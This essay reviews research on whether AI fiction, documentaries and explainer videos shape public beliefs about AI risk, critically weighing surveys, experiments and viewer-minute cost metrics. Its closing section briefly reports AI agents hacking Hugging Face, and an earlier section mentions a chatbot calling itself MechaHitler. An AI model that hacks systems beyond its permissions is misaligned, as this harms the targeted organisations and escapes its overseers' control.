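Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a kind of story gradually makes its picture of the world seem normal. George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed it in the 1970s to explain how television as a whole shapes people's sense of society, and later researchers applied it to single genres such as science fiction. Someone who has seen computers turn on their owners in fifty films may come to feel that this is what clever computers do, and may be unable to name a film that gave them the idea. If most AI films are menacing, the theory predicts that people who watch more of them will be more afraid of AI. It also predicts that the fear builds up over years, so one extra film makes little difference.

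Psychologists suspect that narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, makes people less critical of what the story implies. Someone reading a newspaper column in favour of robot carers may stop to think of objections, but someone watching a film in which a robot carer helps an old thief plan a burglary is too busy wondering whether they will get away with it. If they are right, the effect should appear quickly and be strongest in the most absorbed viewers. Its direction should depend on the story, so a film could make people either fonder of robots or more afraid of them.

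Researchers can test transportation in an afternoon by showing viewers a film and asking how absorbed they were. Cultivation is much harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign people to watch robot films for twenty years, so most studies of it are correlational surveys.

### The hopes and fears in AI stories

Either theory's predictions about AI depend on what the stories contain. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study portrayals of AI, sorted the hopes and fears in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four pairs. Each hope tends to turn into the matching fear when people lose control of the technology. The table adds a familiar example to each pair.

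| Hope | Matching fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: people live far longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity in the process | *Black Mirror*, where digital copies of people live on happily in one episode and as prisoners in another |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody is needed | *WALL-E*, where machines do everything and people sit idle |
| Gratification: AI satisfies every desire | Alienation: people stop needing each other | *Her*, where a man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
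| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns on its owners | *The Terminator*, where a defence computer attacks humanity |

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then asked a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom about all eight ideas. Ease was the only one that excited respondents more than it worried them. Even the hope of a much longer life worried them more than it excited them.

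The same ideas come up when people describe the future in their own words. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 Budapest students in non-technical subjects, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely. The bad futures were vivid and full of uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Descriptions of the good futures were short and mostly about ease, with robots washing the dishes and hospitals improving. The students mentioned only a few films with anything positive in them, such as *Star Wars* and *Her*.

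Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap. They asked separately what the students thought would really happen, and few expected the disasters they had described. Most thought science fiction contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Of the 60 students, two considered science fiction highly realistic and six considered it entirely unrealistic. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that people get the possibilities they consider from films even when nobody believes the plot.

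It is less clear that films created the gap. A disaster may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever people have watched, because it involves events. Interviewing people who had never encountered these stories would help test this, but such people are hard to find. Even students who disliked science fiction had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from jokes and friends.

### Reminding people of killer robots

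Carpenter and Young, who answered Finn in Good Authority, tested whether a reminder of such films changes opinions about autonomous weapons. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither change had a significant effect on opinions in the sample as a whole.

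Carpenter had already tested the label by itself and reported the result on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She asked 500 Americans about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". Their answers were almost the same, and nearly 40% of all respondents strongly opposed the weapons. With groups of this size, chance can easily produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the test could have missed a small effect. But it rules out the phrase as the cause of most of the opposition.

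People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. The effect of question order is better evidence that films matter than the difference between the two groups, because the researchers randomized the order. But this is one subgroup in one survey, and researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find a pattern by chance.

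Nobody in either survey watched anything, and an entire film could have quite a different effect from a few words.

### What a whole film did

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch the whole of either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The films came out in the same summer, are nearly the same length and had the same IMDb rating, but only the first has a robot. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

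The robot film had a large effect on understanding. Its viewers scored a full point higher on a five-point scale of how clearly they could picture what a service robot does for elderly people, and the gap was still 0.97 of a point two weeks later. Their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 of a point higher, a difference well within what chance would produce. With so few students, that estimate is very rough, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

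Appel and colleagues still concluded that science fiction makes people more accepting of new technology, because they found an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. Students were randomly assigned to see the film, so the experiment can show that it gave them a clearer idea of the robots. The later links are only correlations, and a student who already liked robots would score high on both of the later questions. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may put some people off it, which would explain why the film had little persuasive effect even though it taught students a lot.

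The experiment also gives little support to transportation. Students found the two films equally absorbing, averaging 5.2 out of 7, and the robot film's effect did not depend on how absorbed they were. Only 29 people saw that film, though, so a weak pattern would have gone unnoticed. *Robot and Frank* is also a gentle story, and Appel and colleagues say that a film about a dangerous invention might produce more negative results.

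A story's setting may also matter. In an experiment by Rapp and others, people used information from fantasy stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from stories with everyday settings. Perhaps a spaceship or a time traveller reminds viewers that they are watching fiction. If so, a believable drama about a bank's AI system could persuade people more than a film about an army of robots.

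### Dystopian stories and political violence

The best evidence that fiction can change a moral judgment comes from research that isn't about AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction with about 970 people, 272 of them adults recruited online and the rest mostly students. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a murderous government, and watched scenes from the film. Others got a similar extract from the *Divergent* series. Everyone then rated how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

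The table shows the average position of the slider for the dystopian group, followed by the average for the comparison group.

| Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* and no media, online adults | 20 and 12 | 22 and 13 |
| *Divergent* and no media, online adults | 18 and 12 | 24 and 13 |
| *The Hunger Games* and no media, students | 31 and 24 | 31 and 22 |
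| *The Hunger Games* and no media, new group of students | 30 and 25 | 29 and 24 |
| *The Hunger Games* and news of real protests, same new group | 30 and 23 | 29 and 23 |

Violent images alone don't seem to explain this. Students who watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no dystopian politics, were not significantly more willing to justify violence than students who watched nothing. Jones and Paris also found no sign that dystopian fiction lowered people's trust in politicians or their belief that they themselves could make a difference.

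In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris described the rise in the first experiment as about eight percentage points. This is a change in the average position of a slider, so it doesn't mean that eight more people in every hundred came to support violence. Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average stayed at or below 31, well towards the "never" end.

Jones and Paris's claim that fiction can be more powerful than news needs more caution. It rests on their last experiment, in which some students read and watched real reports of the anti-government protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. Students who saw *The Hunger Games* scored higher on questions about violent protest and armed rebellion than students who saw the news. But the online appendix shows that their scores were not significantly higher than those of students who saw no media. Part of the gap between the fiction and news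 groups arose because the news group scored slightly below the group with no media. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which can detect only a rise and are therefore easier to pass. On these tests, the difference between the fiction and news groups was significant for violent protest but not for armed rebellion.

Combined, the three experiments still show a rise of six or seven points after *The Hunger Games*, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise was no smaller among people who already knew the series and may have been larger. This partly answers the worry that experiments can't detect the effect of stories everyone has grown up with, because further exposure still made a difference. However, participants answered within minutes, and the questions closely matched the story, which encourages its audience to side with rebels. A comparable AI experiment would show people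 a film about heroes who destroy a dangerous computer and then ask whether governments should shut down AI companies.

### Why viewing habits cannot settle the matter

Surveys of what people watch are cheaper than experiments and reach many more people. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and how they felt about robots. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative they were about robots (r = −0.28). Cultivation theory predicts the opposite if robot films are mostly frightening, and about half of those on the list were. Individually, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* made a significant difference. All three have likeable robots, and the effects were small.

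Films may not have caused the correlation of 0.28 that Riek and colleagues found. Imagine 2,000 people, half of them technology enthusiasts, and suppose that no film ever changes anyone's mind. Suppose that 85% of the enthusiasts watch a lot of robot films, compared with 15% of the others, and that 70% of the enthusiasts like robots, compared with 30% of the others. The heavy viewers are then 850 enthusiasts and 150 others, and 640 of these 1,000 people like robots. Only 360 of the 1,000 light viewers do. A survey of all 2,000 people would show a gap of 28 percentage points and the same correlation of 0.28, even though the films had no effect.

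Riek and colleagues acknowledge that science-fiction fans are probably already interested in technology. This is more likely in their sample, because 132 of the respondents were at a special screening of *Blade Runner* in London and were about to enter a room with a real robot.

Carpenter and Young found the opposite, that heavy viewers were more hostile to the machines in question. The two results don't have to conflict, because a person can like the idea of a robot carer and hate the idea of a robot soldier. But we can conclude little from a link between films and attitudes until we know which machines the questions were about.

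Interviewing the same people twice helps show whether media changed their views, but it doesn't settle the question. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again about six months later. On average, people who watched more science fiction at the start had not changed their minds about AI more than other people had. But people who followed technology news nearly every day had become more favourable to AI than people who rarely followed it, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. News coverage of AI was mostly positive at the time.

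Brewer and colleagues found some evidence that averages can hide opposite effects in different people. Science fiction was associated with growing support for AI among people who also followed technology news, and with shrinking support among people who often talked about technology with friends and family. In an earlier experiment they also describe, participants were most supportive of AI when they saw pictures of helpful robots with text about social progress, and least supportive when they saw menacing machines such as Skynet with text about a technology out of control. How people interpret fiction may therefore depend on something else, such as a news story or a conversation. In the survey, though, adding these combinations to the statistical model only raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

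Six months is also a short time to test a theory about decades of viewing. If films had shaped people's attitudes long before 2020, the effect would already have been present in the first interview, so it would not show up as a change. But even in the first interview, people who watched more science fiction were not significantly more for or against AI.

A survey in February 2024 asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of mind uploading, and people who said they became immersed in it thought both technologies more likely. Although many such stories end badly, even a frightening film shows people what an invention might look like. *The Lawnmower Man*, a horror film from 1992, made some people enthusiastic about virtual reality.

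However, people who already hoped to live on in a computer may simply enjoy films about it. The measure of absorption is also flawed. The researchers gave a score of zero to anyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month, so a high score partly reflects how often a person watches. People who followed science news were also more favourable on every question, a more consistent result than the one for fiction.

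### When people say a film influenced them

Of the 60 students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed, 52 said science fiction had influenced how they saw AI. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

People's own accounts of whether science fiction influenced them are weak evidence. Eight interviewees denied any influence, but seven of them had brought up science fiction on their own during the interview. It may have influenced them more than they knew, or they may have been right and mentioned *The Matrix* only because it is a quick way to explain an idea to a stranger. The transcripts don't show which explanation is correct. The answers of the 52 who said it had influenced them are no easier to interpret, because people infer from remembering a film that it must have affected them. Most could name only one or two titles, and repeated questions about science fiction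 give interviewees a reason to think it matters.

People can also mean very different things by "influenced." A student might mean that *I, Robot* made her afraid, or that it gave her a picture of AI she doesn't believe. A few students in Budapest found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI in reaction. All of these people could truthfully answer on a questionnaire that films had influenced them, so counting those answers doesn't show whether films make the public more afraid.

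In a 2020 American survey, Brewer and colleagues asked people, without mentioning films, what first came to mind at the words "artificial intelligence". Of the 1,936 respondents, 11% named something from science fiction, and only 35 people mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 13% described AI as a danger, but heavy science-fiction viewers were no more likely to do so than anyone else. People who named a film were no more opposed to AI than people who didn't.

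Fiction may also be losing influence as people use AI themselves. In the interviews from 2021–22, many students in Budapest had never used anything more advanced than Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. In 2024–25, many of those interviewed had used ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. These were different students, so the comparison is rough. But some of the later group thought ChatGPT made the films seem more realistic.

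### Presidents, generals and campaigners

Officials watch films too, and influencing one viewer in the White House could matter more than influencing millions elsewhere. The best-documented case is Ronald Reagan's. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days after watching it, Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he had thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computer systems.

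This is stronger evidence than most such stories offer because Reagan's question was followed by an investigation and then a signed order. Nobody can know whether the government would have acted anyway. The film prompted Reagan to ask the question, and specialists answered it. The film's writers had also consulted specialists, including Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned about this weakness in 1967.

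The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and many people linked it to the film. But Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard what voice cloning could do, and the White House had been negotiating with AI companies before the film reached cinemas. Reed's anecdote can't show that the order would have been different without the film.

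Novels may have had a deeper influence than either film. Jones and Paris mention in Good Authority that the political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers shaped important parts of American foreign policy under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. The claim is about how officials pictured war and rival powers, so it is at most a precedent for AI.

Most of the other evidence is officials referring to films. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collected examples from the American military. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" about machines that could decide to kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Reynolds worries that such language makes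 an arms race sound sensible and distracts from the duller ways armies already use AI, such as sorting data to choose targets.

He may be right, but a quotation shows only that an official expected the audience to know the film. Work was worried about Chinese and Russian weapons and could have made the same point without mentioning the film. The name "Star Wars" for Reagan's missile defence programme is equally weak evidence, because a nickname can't show why Reagan proposed the programme. When the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels in 1985, he objected that nobody could trust the software.

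Officials can also find science fiction unhelpful. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". Films had made the idea familiar, but he thought they had also made it easier to dismiss. Kelsey Piper makes the same complaint about warnings of extinction from AI.

The campaign against autonomous weapons is a clearer case, because campaigners used fiction on purpose. Carpenter (2016) interviewed its leaders and observed its main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, so she could ask them about films directly. She cites a 2014 post on the campaign's website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The campaigners were using a popular film to promote an aim they already had, so the post isn't evidence that films gave them that aim. Carpenter's survey for Duck of Minerva had found that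 the phrase "killer robots" had almost no effect on public opinion, but she thought it did affect how the media covered the campaign. Press coverage can bring a subject to diplomats' attention even when it doesn't change public opinion.

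## Whether documentaries, books and videos that argue a case change beliefs

Documentaries, books and explainer videos about AI risk should be easier to test than *The Terminator*, because they argue for a conclusion and researchers can ask whether the audience accepts it. People usually rate the danger higher right after an article, video or talk than they did before. But the best-known studies had no comparison group and no later follow-up, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is a real change of mind. An older experiment with both found an effect of about half a point on a ten-point scale, about two-thirds of which remained after a month.

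### Ten surveys of articles and videos

In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about existential risks. The group published the results in 2023. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults, 50 for each survey, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They answered the same questions before and after reading a news article or watching a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The rise was larger after videos than after articles, apparently by 4.8 percentage points.

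Georgiadis also asked people to rank events that might cause human extinction. She counted someone as more aware if they added AI to their list or ranked it higher than before. Depending on the survey, between 26% and 64% of participants met this criterion, and the average was 40%.

A reader of her summary questioned the scoring because it counted rises as an effect and falls as no effect. Suppose 100 people look at a blank screen between the two sets of questions. Because their first estimates were guesses, 30 people go up by ten points the second time, 30 go down by ten points and 40 repeat their first answer. Under this scoring, the blank screen would count as raising awareness in 30% of viewers, even though the average estimate didn't change.

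The flaw can't explain most of what Georgiadis found. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and that average includes the people whose estimates fell. Random answers wouldn't produce many rises on the ranking question either, because only about 7% of participants named AI at the start. If people had named it at random at that rate both times, about 6% would have added it to their second list, far fewer than 40%.

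A bigger problem is that the participants had just been reading about AI. Someone asked to name threats to humanity straight after reading an article about one of them will easily think of that one, and the demand effect may also make them more likely to name it. Even so, about 60% of participants neither added AI to the list nor moved it up.

If guessing the purpose were the whole explanation, the ten surveys should have given similar results. With 50 people in each, chance alone would put most of them between about 26% and 54%, so the best result of 64% suggests that the choice of article or video made some difference. A CNN clip did especially well. One commenter credited the fame of Stephen Hawking, who appears in it, and another credited the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat. These surveys can't show which explanation is right, or whether video works better than print, because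 the videos had different speakers and arguments from the articles.

The sample may also overstate the effect on the public. Another commenter warned that Prolific's American participants are unusually liberal and well educated. Georgiadis found that people with a bachelor's degree moved about three points more than others, so having too many graduates in the sample would raise the average.

The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. The table shows the average rises reported in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, several of which are approximate.

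| Article or video | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive, but *Time* published both the most effective article and one of the two least effective, by the first measure. The Fox News video raised people's estimates about twice as much as the second *Time* article did, but raised their concern only about half as much. With 50 people per item, much of this ordering may be due to chance.

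### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a survey of the audience at a talk about the book. The talk took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that a model trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

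Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 people and replaced each range with its midpoint. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that is only one range higher, so someone whose estimate went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

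These people were unusual to begin with. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about the companies, gave a median answer of 5%. People who attend an evening event to hear the case that AI will kill everyone are probably worried already, though the same is largely true of people who buy the book.

The table divides the audience by how much they said they had heard about the subject before. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

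| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Random guessing is an unlikely explanation. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. If both directions were equally likely, at least 29 rises would occur only about once in 17,000 tries. Kestin and Soares also report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if the event pushed people upwards than if it didn't. That figure overstates the evidence, because they chose the best-fitting rate of rises after seeing the answers, and any uneven split would then give a ratio above one. Neither calculation can show whether people changed their minds or were just being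 polite.

People's answers to the second survey may well reflect politeness towards Soares, who gave the talk and co-authored both the book and the study. They filled it in straight after listening to him. Their anonymity reduced the pressure to please him but, as the paper acknowledges, couldn't remove it. There was no comparison group at a talk on an unrelated subject, such as black holes, and no later survey.

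The analysis includes only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. Forty of the others answered the first survey but not the second. If none of those 40 changed their views, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The finding that newcomers changed their views most is plausible, since they had the most to learn. But the survey didn't ask about earlier familiarity until after the event. People who found much of the event new may have then decided that they had known little beforehand, and they may also be the people it impressed.

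None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. If experts were as likely to move up as the rest of the audience, there would be only about a 2% chance that none of the ten would, which suggests that experts were harder to persuade. Two people are too few to show that the talk reassured experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but the experts may have already heard Soares's arguments.

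People also left more confident in their estimates, and the newcomers' confidence grew most. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people genuinely updated their beliefs. I would expect any persuasive talk to raise confidence, whether or not its arguments were sound.

### Essays tested against a placebo

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an experiment with a stronger design. In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, assigned readers one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Birth dates have nothing to do with opinions about AI, so this works about as well as assigning the essays at random.

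Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the four AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of Carroll's, and the differences among the four were small enough to be due to chance. In the Observatory's second round, which had no placebo, concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 on a similar scale. The lack of a placebo may explain some of the larger increase, but Alexander's readers also knew more about the subject, and 60% were already fairly familiar with it.

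Alexander worried about demand effects, so he asked only half the participants for their views beforehand, leaving the others with no earlier answer to raise. Both halves responded the same way, which is mildly reassuring. But a commenter pointed out that readers could still tell when an essay was trying to persuade them, and wondered whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the experiment.

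The essays emphasized different steps of the argument, but Alexander found little sign that each was most convincing on the steps it covered best. Average answers rose slightly on four of his five questions about the steps, such as whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (6.4 to 6.8) and whether it would then defeat humanity (6.8 to 7.1). He suggested that people who become more worried in general may raise their answers to everything. If so, the essays mainly made readers more worried rather than convincing them of particular steps, but his data were too noisy to be sure.

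A month later, average concern had fallen by about 0.2, leaving an effect of about 0.3, which was most of the original rise. However, only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. If everyone who dropped out had returned to their original opinion, the remaining effect would be about 0.2. This is still the best evidence that an argument about AI risk can have an effect beyond the day someone reads it.

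Other researchers have since randomized what people read about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines to the public, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave longer passages to AI experts. An Oxford master's dissertation, which its author summarized in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Frightening messages raised people's sense of the risk the most, but support for regulation depended more on whether the message convinced people that regulation would work. A frightening documentary could therefore win less support for the laws its makers want than a calmer film about what those laws would achieve.

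The weakest method is to ask people how much their views have changed. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of people who had just read a three-minute explainer said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. They may be right, or they may be reporting how worrying they found the explainer.

### Whether video persuades more than text

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) used two experiments with 7,609 Americans to test whether video persuades people more than text does. Participants watched a clip, read its transcript or received no information. One experiment used 48 political advertisements, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19.

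MIT News' *Is watching believing?* reports that people were somewhat more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw it on video, but that video's advantage in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large. David Rand, one of the researchers, compared this to an advertisement for stain remover, where you can believe the stain came out of the shirt and still not want to buy the product.

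MIT News also reports that the gap between no information and a transcript was as large as the gap between a transcript and a video, which would mean that video had about twice the effect of text. The researchers could still call video's advantage over text minimal because both effects were small.

The format alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Georgiadis's videos did better than her articles. People in her surveys who watched a video also heard different arguments, from different speakers, than those who read an article. Comparing a video with its own transcript removes that difference, but it also removes any reason to choose the video in the first place. Rand noted that people scrolling through a feed may be more likely to stop for a clip than for a block of text, so video could influence more people even if it is only slightly more persuasive.

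In her 2023 doctoral thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, Chloe Wittenberg followed some participants for longer. Both videos and texts changed their political opinions, and the change was still visible several days later. She also found that political videos attract more attention on social media than news articles do, but that people choosing between formats in an experiment did not consistently prefer video.

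*Let's Get Reel*, a preprint posted in September 2026, suggests that detail matters more than moving pictures. The experiment compared four ways of presenting a foreign-policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone and a short summary. The video did no better than the long text alone and slightly worse than the text with images, although the researchers had expected it to have the largest effect on emotions and policy preferences. All three long versions did better than the short summary on nearly every measure.

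Neither set of experiments was about AI risk. The closest registered trial from 2026 is Bottan and Preuss's *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*. They planned to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or a control video on an unrelated idea in economics, and then ask about jobs, inequality and regulation of AI. The registry entry from June lists no results, and the trial concerns employment, so it won't test whether a film can convince people that AI might kill them.

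No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch *The AI Doc* or read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Experiments with short clips are a poor substitute. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviewed ten years of experiments of this kind in the journal PNAS and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. *The AI Doc* lasts 104 minutes, about 62 times as long. Its effect might be much larger than a clip's, or viewers might absorb most of the message early and then hear the same conclusion repeated.

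### Counting viewer-minutes

Donors who pay for videos about AI risk can't wait for such experiments, so some of them estimate value from audience figures. Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The evaluator rates the others. Audience measures how important the viewers are, with 1 for a random person and most ratings between 0.1 and 100. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

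*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, or nine minutes, people watched about 4.56 million minutes in total. Shepherd won a $20,000 prize for the film, and taking that as its cost gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality ratings. Abramovitch estimated that good channels achieve 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar.

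The score is sensitive to every input. One podcaster told Abramovitch that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular interviews. If viewers watched the same share of *Writing Doom*, it would score 82. If the film cost $10,000, its original score would double. Abramovitch's data also contained mistakes, and the same podcaster calculated that correcting the figures for his short clips would raise their score from 18 to 389.

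The ratings matter even more. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, another channel about AI risk, 4, partly because people working in the field had told him that Miles influenced them. That difference alone triples a score. Someone who thinks AI companies should go faster could rate the alignment of *Writing Doom* at −1 and get −228 from the same viewing figures. Abramovitch is open about this and invites people to insert their own values, but two donors who agree on all the facts can still rank the channels in opposite orders.

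The basic objection to the unit is that it measures exposure rather than learning. YouTube's figures don't show whether viewers understood a video, believed it or remembered it the next day. A minute that changes someone's mind counts the same as a minute that plays with nobody watching. The formula also assumes that every minute counts equally, but one critic, Michael Dickens, argued that the hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act because of a one-minute video, and that longer works are more likely to lead them to act.

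*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* argued for counting the actions viewers take. A video by the small channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per hundred views. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI had 1.4 million views but reportedly led to many fewer emails, and even 2,000 would have been only 0.14 per hundred views.

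Emails sent by viewers are better evidence than minutes watched that a video made someone act. They are weak evidence that it changed anyone's beliefs, because the people most willing to write were probably worried before they watched it. Counting emails would also undervalue a video that starts someone thinking about a change of career five years later. And beliefs can change without leading to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization.

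### What 80,000 Hours knows about its own videos

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has published unusually detailed figures about its first two long videos. The first retells the *AI 2027* scenario, and the second is about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. The organization had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but by the end of 2025 it had 8.9 million. The second had 2.7 million.

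| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar, before ratings | 525 | 144 |

The last row is the minutes watched divided by the cost. By this measure, the first video did more than twice as well as *Writing Doom*, and the second did worse.

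80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watches its videos and whether watching changes what they do, and calls this its biggest open question. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The project's value depends on where in this hundredfold range the true figure falls, which nobody has measured.

More than 97% of the people who rated the *AI 2027* video liked it, but much of the praise the team quotes is for the lighting, the writing and the presenter. Others complained that the video was speculative or alarmist. Few viewers commented (about four comments per thousand views), and someone can admire how a video is made without accepting its forecast.

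If the video raised each viewer's estimate of the chance of extinction by 6.8 points, as Georgiadis's articles and clips seemed to, it would still have little effect on the national average. Even if all 8.9 million views came from different American adults, which they certainly did not, the video would have reached about one adult in thirty. The average estimate would rise by about 0.2 points, again too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

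### Why events make 2026 so hard to read

The dates offer little support for linking *The AI Doc* to the alarming polls of September 2026. The film opened in American cinemas on 27 March, but Pew's national average had barely moved by June. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, so worry was already widespread before the summer.

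The real incidents began in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, the Anthropic researcher resigned and the film came out on Netflix. Pollsters ran surveys in those same weeks, but they mostly asked different questions from those in the June surveys, so it isn't even clear how much worry rose over the summer.

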